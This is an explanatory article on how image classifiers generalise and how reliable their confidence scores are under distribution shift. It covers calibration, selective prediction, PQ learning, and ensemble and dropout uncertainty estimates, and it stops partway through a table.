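# Model reliability and generalisation on out-of-distribution inputs

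## What reliability, generalisation and unfamiliar inputs mean

In machine learning, generalisation is a model's accuracy on inputs absent from its training data. Reliability is how well the model's confidence scores show which of its answers are right and which inputs it should not answer at all. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and the difference matters most when inputs come from a different source than the training data. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tumour detector trained on one hospital's tissue images, which may perform poorly at another hospital where staff collect images differently or the patients differ. The detector generalises well if it gets most of the new images right, and it is reliable if its scores are lower on the images it gets wrong, so that a pathologist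 can take over those cases.

Researchers have studied both properties mainly in image classifiers, and most of the vocabulary comes from there.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, nearly all the layers serve to turn the picture into a vector of numbers, the features. The last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, which can take any real value. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

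$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. That $p_k$, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the usual baseline measure of confidence.

If a classifier has two classes, ape and bear, logits of 3 for ape and 1 for bear give ape a probability of 0.88. Logits of 13 and 11 give the same probability because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Softmax also can't assign any probability to "neither". The two probabilities must sum to one, so one of them is at least 0.5 even when the input is a photograph of a house number. With $K$ classes, the highest probability is at least $1/K$.

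The confidence score doesn't have to be the MSP. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out in *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that it can even come from a separate model that has no influence on the answers. The score has to lie between 0 and 1 only if it is read as a probability, and it can be any real number if it is only used to rank inputs.

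### Shifted images and new classes

Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. The OOD category is very broad and includes two kinds of change that call for opposite behaviour from a model.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the known labels still apply. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines this formally as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, between training and test, while the distribution of labels given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, the cars in a street photograph taken at night are still cars. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that the model was never taught, such as a bicycle shown to a classifier with no bicycle class. Both examples come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection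 and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), which treats the two shifts as independent axes. An input can therefore show both shifts at once, as with a bicycle photographed at night.

Terms vary between papers. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) uses "label shift" for semantic shift, although elsewhere in statistics that phrase usually means a change in how common each class is. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses "new-class shift".

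The right output depends on the type of shift. The model should label the night-time car "car" and give no answer for the bicycle. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test detection. They allow exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from the training distribution, whether or not its label is known.

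Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) argue in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* that what they call subtype shift fits neither category cleanly. For example, a classifier may learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats, and then receive a ship. The label "vehicle" is still correct, as under covariate shift, but the kind of object has changed rather than the look of the picture.

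Researchers also grade new classes by how much they resemble the training data. For the ape-or-bear classifier, Jaeger and colleagues call a meerkat near-OOD, because it is another animal, and a house number far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) uses other collections of everyday objects as near-OOD, and house numbers, handwritten digits and textures as far-OOD. Its near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while its far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) equates near-OOD with hard and far-OOD with easy.

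"Near" is slightly misleading here, as Jaeger and colleagues complain. A blurred ape is surely nearer to the training data than any meerkat, yet tests of OOD detection had mostly left out blurred apes. *OpenOOD v1.5* includes such images in its "full-spectrum" tests but counts them as in-distribution. The same blurred photograph is therefore OOD by the formal definition and in-distribution on a leading benchmark, so a claim that a method "detects OOD inputs" means little unless the reader knows which convention it uses.

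### Three ways to be wrong

Liang and colleagues sort the errors of a deployed classifier by the input that causes them. The ape-or-bear classifier can make all three.

- It can give a wrong answer on familiar data. A photograph of a bear from the same source as the training photographs comes back as "ape", perhaps because the animal is half hidden or because the model fits its training data poorly.
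- It can give any answer at all on an unknown class. The meerkat is neither ape nor bear, so both available labels are wrong.
- It can give a wrong answer on a shifted input of a known class. A blurred ape, or an ape of a breed missing from the training set, comes back as "bear".

Only the mistake about the blurred ape is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation. The mistake about the half-hidden bear is a failure to generalise within the training distribution, and it lowers the model's ordinary test accuracy. The meerkat doesn't test generalisation in either sense, because a model that can only label images as apes or bears has no correct label for it.

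The distinction matters much less for reliability. If the classifier wrongly returns "bear" with a high score and nobody notices, it misleads the person relying on it in the same way in every case. Jaeger and colleagues call these silent failures and divide the work of avoiding them into two tasks: preventing errors, which accuracy measures, and using the scores to detect the errors that remain.

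Separate research communities have studied the three errors. Research on selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its score passes a threshold, has focused on errors on familiar data, while research on OOD detection has focused on unknown classes. Robustness researchers have tried to make classifiers more accurate on shifted inputs and, as Liang and colleagues note, have ignored confidence.

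Research communities use the word "unknown" differently. According to Choi and colleagues, an unknown input in selective classification is one that the model gets wrong, while in OOD detection it is one from a novel class. Only the first definition depends on the model. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) observes that evaluations of OOD detection depend only on the task and the training set, so an image keeps its OOD label even if the classifier gets it right. A detector could therefore score perfectly on its own test and still accept every image of a known class that the classifier gets wrong, such as a half-hidden bear labelled "ape".

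### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Suppose two models each classify the same ten shifted images, and each gets seven right. Model A gives its three errors the lowest scores of the ten. Model B gives its three errors the highest. From the highest score to the lowest, their answers look like this:

| Position by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
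| Model A | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Model B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |

On accuracy nobody could tell the models apart: both stand at 70%, so they generalise equally well to these images. Now let each model answer only the seven images with its highest scores and pass the other three to a person. Model A is right on 7 of 7. Model B is right on 4 of 7, which is worse than if it had answered everything. (In the terms of selective prediction, coverage is 70% for both, and selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, is 0 for A and 43% for B.)

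Models A and B differ in how well their scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Model A orders all 21 correctly, so its AUROC is 1, and Model B orders none correctly, so its AUROC is 0. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. If a third model gave one wrong answer the highest score and the other two the lowest, it would order 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, and 6 of its 7 highest-scored answers would be right.

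Model B is an extreme case. Anyone with the correct labels could reverse its scores and get a perfect ranking. But the user of a deployed model does not have the labels, which is why the scores matter.

A model's ranking of inputs by confidence can change even when its answers don't. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer (a widely used type of image network) with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.95 when they computed MSP with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers (the default) and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Lower precision rounded many high probabilities to exactly 1, which left those inputs tied.

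OOD detection also uses AUROC, but for a different comparison. There, AUROC is the probability that the score puts a familiar input and a foreign input in the right order. A high AUROC for this comparison does not imply a high AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration is a third property, and people often take it for ranking. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers with a score of 0.8 turn out correct 80% of the time. The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ inputs:

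$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model can have either property without the other. If a model scored all ten images at 0.7 and got seven right, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would be useless for choosing which images to pass on. If Model A scored its right answers at 0.99 and its wrong ones at 0.98, its ranking would be perfect, but its average confidence of 0.987 would exceed its accuracy by almost 29 points.

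Galil and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary stock-market models. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor using the second model never has to lose money, because they can ignore every forecast marked 0.4. Yet its ECE is 0.4, while the first model's is zero. Which property matters depends on the use. A doctor who weighs a reported 80% against other evidence needs calibration, while a system that only decides which cases to hand over needs ranking.

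All three properties can get worse together, but by quite different amounts. Su and colleagues trained networks on 25 broad ImageNet categories and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data. For ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones, while average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. The ECE rose from 2.5 to 21.7 points. Across this and their other datasets, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers dropped by 0.05 to 0.18. These networks started from random weights, and Su and colleagues report that pretraining on ImageNet reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it. Older designs may also partly explain overconfidence on this scale. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports much more stable calibration in current-generation models, though on corrupted and unusually difficult images rather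 than new subtypes.

### Outliers

An outlier is an input in a low-density region, which means that few other inputs resemble it. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. The two terms are often used loosely as synonyms, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a low-density region may well be part of the training distribution, so an outlier doesn't prove that the distribution has shifted.

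An odd view of an aeroplane in the training set is an outlier among the aeroplanes, but it is not foreign, and a good classifier should still label it "aeroplane". *TRUST* (2025), by Harikumar and Rana, scores each image by how similar its features are to those of a nearby version that the model classifies with near certainty. Within CIFAR-10, the lowest scores in each class went to unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. Adding noise to test images also moved their scores away from those of the training set. A low score could therefore come from a rare picture, a labelling mistake or a degraded input.

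Conversely, an input can belong to a class absent from the training data without being an outlier in the network's feature space. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', since nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart.

It is still unclear whether better generalisation brings better reliability once the data shift. Model B shows that accuracy on shifted inputs does not guarantee useful scores, but the two might still tend to improve together in real networks. The early evidence is mixed and comes from tests on familiar data. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared, larger and more accurate members of one family of architectures ranked their answers better but were worse calibrated, while the reverse was true in another family.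 It is also unclear whether one score per input can distinguish typical data from outliers, if a network can rate a rare aeroplane as more unusual than a dog.

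## Selective prediction: answering only when the score is high

Selective prediction can make a model more reliable without changing any of its answers. If an input's score falls below a chosen threshold, the model abstains, and a person or another system handles the case. How well this works depends on the threshold and on how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### Chow's rule

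The idea goes back to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Chow's rule gives the best threshold when mistakes and abstentions have known costs. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. If $p_k$ is the true probability that the input belongs to class $k$, then answering $k$ has an expected cost of $1 - p_k$. The cheapest answer is therefore the most probable class, with an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the input, so the model should answer only if

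$$1 - p_{\max} \le c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p_{\max} \ge 1 - c.$$

If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as asking for a second opinion, $c$ is 0.1 and the model should answer only when it gives its answer a probability of at least 0.9. If $c$ is large enough, the model should never abstain. For example, the ape-or-bear classifier always gives one class a probability of at least 0.5, so it should answer every input once $c$ reaches 0.5.

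The rule requires true probabilities, but a network only supplies estimates such as the MSP. An answer with a score of 0.92 passes the 0.9 threshold. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, their average loss is 0.2, twice the loss from abstaining. Someone with labelled examples could correct for this by raising the threshold, but there may be none after the data shifts.

Often nobody can quantify the harm of an error. A hospital may instead set a maximum error rate and want the model to answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. Or it may know how many cases its staff can review and want the fewest errors among the rest. Both goals depend only on how the scores rank the cases.

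### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

El-Yaniv and Wiener laid the theoretical foundations for this trade-off in 2010, in *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification*. For a classifier $h$, a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$, coverage (the share of inputs answered) and selective risk (the error rate among those answers) are

$$\phi(\tau) = \Pr[g(X) \ge \tau], \qquad R(\tau) = \Pr[h(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) \ge \tau].$$

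"Noise-free" means that the labels contain no randomness and that the learner chooses from a set of classifiers that includes the correct one. In that setting, the learner can approach the ideal trade-off as its training data grow. Real classifiers rarely meet either condition, and their training data are finite.

Lowering the threshold from the highest score accepts one more answer at a time, and plotting selective risk against coverage at each step gives a curve. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives five answers that, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

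| Answers accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Latest answer | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Selective risk with perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The AURC is the mean of the five selective risks, 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last and lower it to 0.130. It couldn't reach zero, because full coverage includes the two wrong answers. The difference of 0.067 is the excess AURC, and all of it comes from the third position, where a wrong answer is ranked above a right one.

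AURC depends on both accuracy and ranking, so a more accurate model can have a better AURC even if it ranks its answers worse. A second model that gets four of its five answers right, with its one error in third place, has an AURC of 0.157, which is better than the first model's 0.197. But the error ranks above two right answers and below the other two, so the second model's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is 0.5, the same as chance, while the first model's is 0.83. Excess AURC reflects this worse ranking, since it is 0.117 for the second model and 0.067 for the first.

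*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to AURC on other grounds. Selective risk is a measure for a single chosen threshold, but AURC averages it over all thresholds. One effect is that confident mistakes weigh heavily. In the five-answer example, an error in first place adds 1 to the risk at the lowest coverage, then one half, one third and so on, for a total of 2.28, while an error in last place adds only 0.2. The paper proposes replacing AURC with AUGRC, which averages the "generalized risk", the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. An error in first place then adds 1 in total and an error in last place still adds 0.2, so confident mistakes still count for more, but by a smaller factor. The five answers have an AUGRC of 0.16, against 0.12 with perfect ranking.

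### Why real classifiers fall short of perfect ranking

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same answers but ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is $a$, this perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1 at any coverage $\phi$ up to $a$, and $a/\phi$ beyond that. The selective-classification gap $\Delta(\phi)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy on the answers it accepts. In the five-answer example, the gap is 1/3 at a coverage of 0.6 and zero at the other four levels. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

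Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources and bound it by their sum:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(\phi) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

Bayes noise is the uncertainty that no model could remove. If a photograph is so blurred that it could equally show an ape or a bear, even the best possible classifier will get half of such photographs wrong. Rabanser and Papernot tested its effect using "two moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Adding noise until the crescents overlapped lowered the accuracy at a given coverage. The same happened with CIFAR images on which human annotators disagreed.

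Approximation error arises when the model is too simple to express the best decision rule, as when a straight line is used to separate two interlocking crescents. A small neural network can separate them. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, the average gap was 0.086 for a small convolutional network and 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18.

Ranking error is the accuracy that the model loses by accepting the wrong inputs. At 60% coverage, for example, it is how much lower the expected accuracy is on the 60% of inputs with the highest scores than on the 60% that the model is actually most likely to get right. Better scores can reduce ranking error even if the model's answers stay the same.

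Statistical noise comes from measuring the gap on a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as many inputs.

The last term covers practical imperfections, mainly shifts between training and test data and training that stops short of the best fit. Setting the threshold from a limited sample adds a smaller error. If a developer picks the threshold for 80% coverage from 1,000 validation inputs, the real coverage will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points. Ties between scores also add a little, such as those caused by low-precision arithmetic in Jaeger and colleagues' vision transformer.

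The sum of these terms is only an upper limit on the gap, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact, since a larger network often reduces both approximation and ranking error. Their formula for approximation error also has a flaw. For two classes, 0 and 1, it averages $|\eta_h(x) - \eta(x)|$, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that the label is 1 and $\eta_h(x)$ is the probability that the classifier is right. If an image certainly belongs to class 0 and the classifier answers 0, then $\eta$ is 0 and $\eta_h$ is 1, so a perfect answer gets the largest possible penalty. One could instead measure how much less likely the classifier is to be right than the best possible classifier, but then the Bayes and approximation terms would add up to the selective risk, which is already an upper limit on the gap. The breakdown is more useful as a list of causes to test one at a time.

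### Better probabilities, same ranking

An obvious remedy for overconfident scores is to calibrate them. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all of a network's logits by the same number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the network's confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the answers don't change.

With two classes, the ranking can't change either, because the MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by the same $T$ keeps them in order. With three or more classes, the ranking can change, as an example from Rabanser and Papernot shows. One input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T = 1$ their MSPs are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T = 3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Raising the temperature brings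 the probabilities of both the first input's other classes closer to that of its top class. The second input's top two classes already had nearly equal probabilities, so only its third class can move much closer to the top.

They argue that such swaps are rare because the two scores must cross at one exact temperature. This is a weak argument, since two inputs trade places if their scores cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen $T$. Their experiment on CIFAR-100 is better evidence. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, gives these results for the average gap and the expected calibration error (lower is better for both):

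| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| Small CNN | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

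Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small network's calibration error but almost none of its gap. Self-adaptive training relabels uncertain examples during training, and the ensembles here average the outputs of five separately trained networks. Both methods changed the order of the answers and narrowed the gap. Ensembles did best with all three architectures, but an ensemble of five small networks still had a gap of 0.065, about twice that of a single ResNet-18, so using a better network helped more than improving the score.

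Temperature scaling can sometimes help with ranking. Galil and colleagues found that it can improve selective prediction, and Rabanser and Papernot accept that small gains are possible. Not every method that changes the ranking improves it. For example, Rabanser's thesis presents vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately, as a recommended way to reorder answers, but Rabanser and Papernot advise against it in their paper, citing evidence that it makes the ranking worse.

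Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the networks contained information about their own errors that the scores didn't capture. They trained a small second network to predict, from a ResNet-18's features, which of its answers would be wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the MSP does, the same features can be used to rank the answers better. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over the MSP grew considerably during training, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near zero for ensembles and self-adaptive training. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs in 196 classes of car, the advantage was small only for ensembles. On CIFAR-10, it was small for every method.

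### When the inputs shift

All of those comparisons used familiar data. Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap under three kinds of covariate shift.

- They sheared the two moons, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them sideways after training. The average gap widened, in one case to 0.116.
- On CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test images with fifteen types of corruption such as noise, blur, snow and compression, the gap rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity.
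- On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, the gap was already 0.081 on familiar data and widened on images from a hospital system absent from the training set.

One study concludes that abstention no longer singles out the easy inputs once the data shift. On CIFAR-10-C, it finds a wider gap between the model's accuracy and that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all coverage levels. Worse ranking may not explain all of this, because the gap also depends on how many errors there are to rank. If a model ranks its answers at random, the expected gap is about 0.05 when 5% of them are wrong and about 0.31 when 40% are wrong. Reporting AUROC at each corruption severity would show how much the ranking itself deteriorated.

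A threshold chosen to keep the error rate below 2% on familiar data can allow a much higher error rate on corrupted images, and users may not be able to tell from the scores.

### What abstention can guarantee under any shift

A model that abstains on everything makes no errors, but it also rejects the familiar inputs that it would have got right. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can do better than this under any distribution shift if it sees unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer. The paper calls this approach PQ learning, after the training distribution $P$ and the test distribution $Q$.

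The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it will answer, and it rejects all other inputs. An unknown function $f$ from a known class with VC dimension $d$ gives the correct labels. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals on a line, where points inside the interval are positive and points outside are negative.

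The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, both of these bounds hold:

$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \le \varepsilon^*,$$

$$\text{where}\quad \varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For intervals, with $\delta = 0.01$ and a million examples of each kind, the learner answers at most 3.1% of test inputs incorrectly and rejects at most 1.5% of familiar inputs. With 10,000 examples of each kind, these limits rise to 26% and 13%.

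The error bound limits the generalized risk (wrong answers as a share of all test inputs) rather than the selective risk (wrong answers as a share of accepted inputs). If the learner accepted only a tenth of the test inputs, a bound of 3% would still allow 30% of its answers to be wrong. The share of test inputs it rejects is at most the rejection rate on familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the test inputs are entirely new, the learner may therefore reject all of them, which might well be the right decision.

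### Why the learner needs test inputs

Suppose a learner has to find an interval on a line, and its training examples include some positive ones. Each edge of the interval must lie between an outermost positive example and the nearest negative example beyond it. The learner can decline to answer for points in those two gaps and make no errors anywhere else.

Suppose all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring examples, but rejecting every gap would reject nearly all inputs, including future familiar ones. If the learner has access to the test inputs, it only has to reject the gaps that contain many of them. It can answer "negative" everywhere else, because few test inputs fall in each remaining gap.

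Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this idea. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled data, then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no classifier that disagrees with $h$ on more than a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs.

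The true function $f$ is one of the candidates, because it fits the training examples perfectly. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, $f$ would disagree with it on exactly those inputs and the search would continue, so few accepted errors remain when it stops. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs from the same distribution. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

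A score computed from each input alone can't provide this guarantee. If an adversary finds one image that the model accepts and gets wrong, they can fill the test set with copies of it. Each copy looks as ordinary as the original, so the attack is detectable only from the large number of near-identical images.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half composed of familiar letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. The other half of the second was thousands of near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel changed slightly. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to classify and abstain together, did well on the set with capitals, rejecting 46% of it with an error rate of 0.8%. On the set with the copies it rejected only 24%, and the reported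 error rate was 77%. (Half of that set was familiar letters, and SelectiveNet was right on almost all of those it answered, so the 77% may describe the copies alone.) A much simpler method trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected whatever clearly looked like test data. It had low error on both sets and rejected few familiar letters. A score for each input was therefore enough to handle the capitals, but handling the adversarial copies required the batch of test inputs.

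### What the guarantee assumes

PQ learning allows the inputs to change completely between training and use, but requires that the same function gives the correct labels in both. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019. Scans of COVID-19 patients look new, but "abnormal" is still the right label. For the ape-or-bear classifier, the theorem covers a blurred ape but not a meerkat, which has no correct label.

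The main theorem also assumes that some function in the class fits the labels perfectly. If the best function has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the test error rate and the rejection rate on familiar inputs both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For $\eta$ = 2%, this limit is 5%.

An arbitrary shift can also increase the amount of labelled data needed. Without a shift, the error of a good learner falls roughly in proportion to $d/n$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under an arbitrary shift, the sum of errors and rejections for some classes can't fall faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. At that rate, reducing the sum tenfold takes a hundred times as many labelled examples, compared with about ten times as many without a shift. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the theorem would require about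 80 billion labelled examples to bring $\varepsilon^*$ down to 0.05. It shows what is possible in principle but gives no usable guarantee for large neural networks.

A model with a valid guarantee can still abstain unfairly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that PQ learning might avoid errors by rejecting members of a group much more often if the training data underrepresent that group, as with commercial gender classifiers that were far less accurate on dark-skinned faces. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse data instead of using PQ learning. A dishonest operator could also make a model abstain unfairly on purpose. Rabanser describes an attack called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its answers accurate. A lender, for example, could use it to send certain applicants into endless reviews and blame the model's uncertainty.

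In testable learning under distribution shift, the learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, but it accepts or rejects the test distribution as a whole. If it accepts, it must output a classifier that has low error on that distribution and never abstains. To prevent it from always refusing, the learner must accept when the test inputs come from the training distribution. This setting suits a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model at all. It is less useful for a stream of mostly familiar images with a few strange ones, because a PQ learner could reject the strange ones and answer the rest.

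### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner receives recordings of an expert's situations and actions in a training environment. From the test environment, it receives only the situations the expert passed through, without the actions. It outputs a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The policy must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

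Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues' method instead compares the policy with a small set of alternatives that fit the training recordings equally well, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. The size of this set doesn't depend on the length of the task. For deterministic policies, neither does the number of recordings needed, as long as the total cost of a run stays bounded.

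The guarantee covers only losses incurred before stopping. In one example, a car trained on dry, sunny roads meets a blizzard and pulls over safely. But the theorem assumes that stopping causes no loss, so someone still has to make sure the car has a safe place to pull over.

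## Uncertainty estimates and how they change under shift

PQ learning needs a batch of test inputs, but a deployed classifier usually has to score each input as it arrives. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a single network. Temperature scaling adjusts that score, while Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles average several predictions for the same input. All three methods can give well-calibrated probabilities on data like the training data, but their calibration worsens by different amounts on shifted data.

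### How the three methods work

Temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the network hasn't trained on. The developer runs the network on these $N$ examples and looks for the single temperature $T$ that makes the correct labels most probable:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i; T)$ is the probability of the correct label $y_i$ after dividing the logits by $T$. Suppose the ape-or-bear classifier's logits always differ by 2, which gives an MSP of 0.88, but only 73% of its answers are right. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the MSP to 0.73. The same temperature then applies to every later input, including blurred photographs that might need a much larger correction.

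Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different random selections, and averages the softmax outputs. It adds no computation to training, but every pass uses the same trained weights, so the passes tend to make the same mistakes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists underestimated uncertainty on OOD inputs among the method's weaknesses.

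A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed averaging their outputs as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, which try to infer a probability distribution over a network's weights. The networks mostly agree on inputs like the training data but may disagree on other inputs, where training constrains their answers much less. Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the resources needed for one.

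### Noise, ignorance and disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels and corresponds to the Bayes noise in Rabanser and Papernot's breakdown. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when the training set has no pictures of a particular breed of ape. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

An ensemble gives a way to estimate the two separately. The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. If the $M$ members of an ensemble predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average is $\bar{p}$, then

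$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The mean member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement term $I$, known as mutual information, estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes $I$ as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. For an ensemble, this is the average reduction from learning which member to believe.

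Three cases with two members show what the split can and can't detect.

| Members' probabilities for "ape" | Average | Total (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
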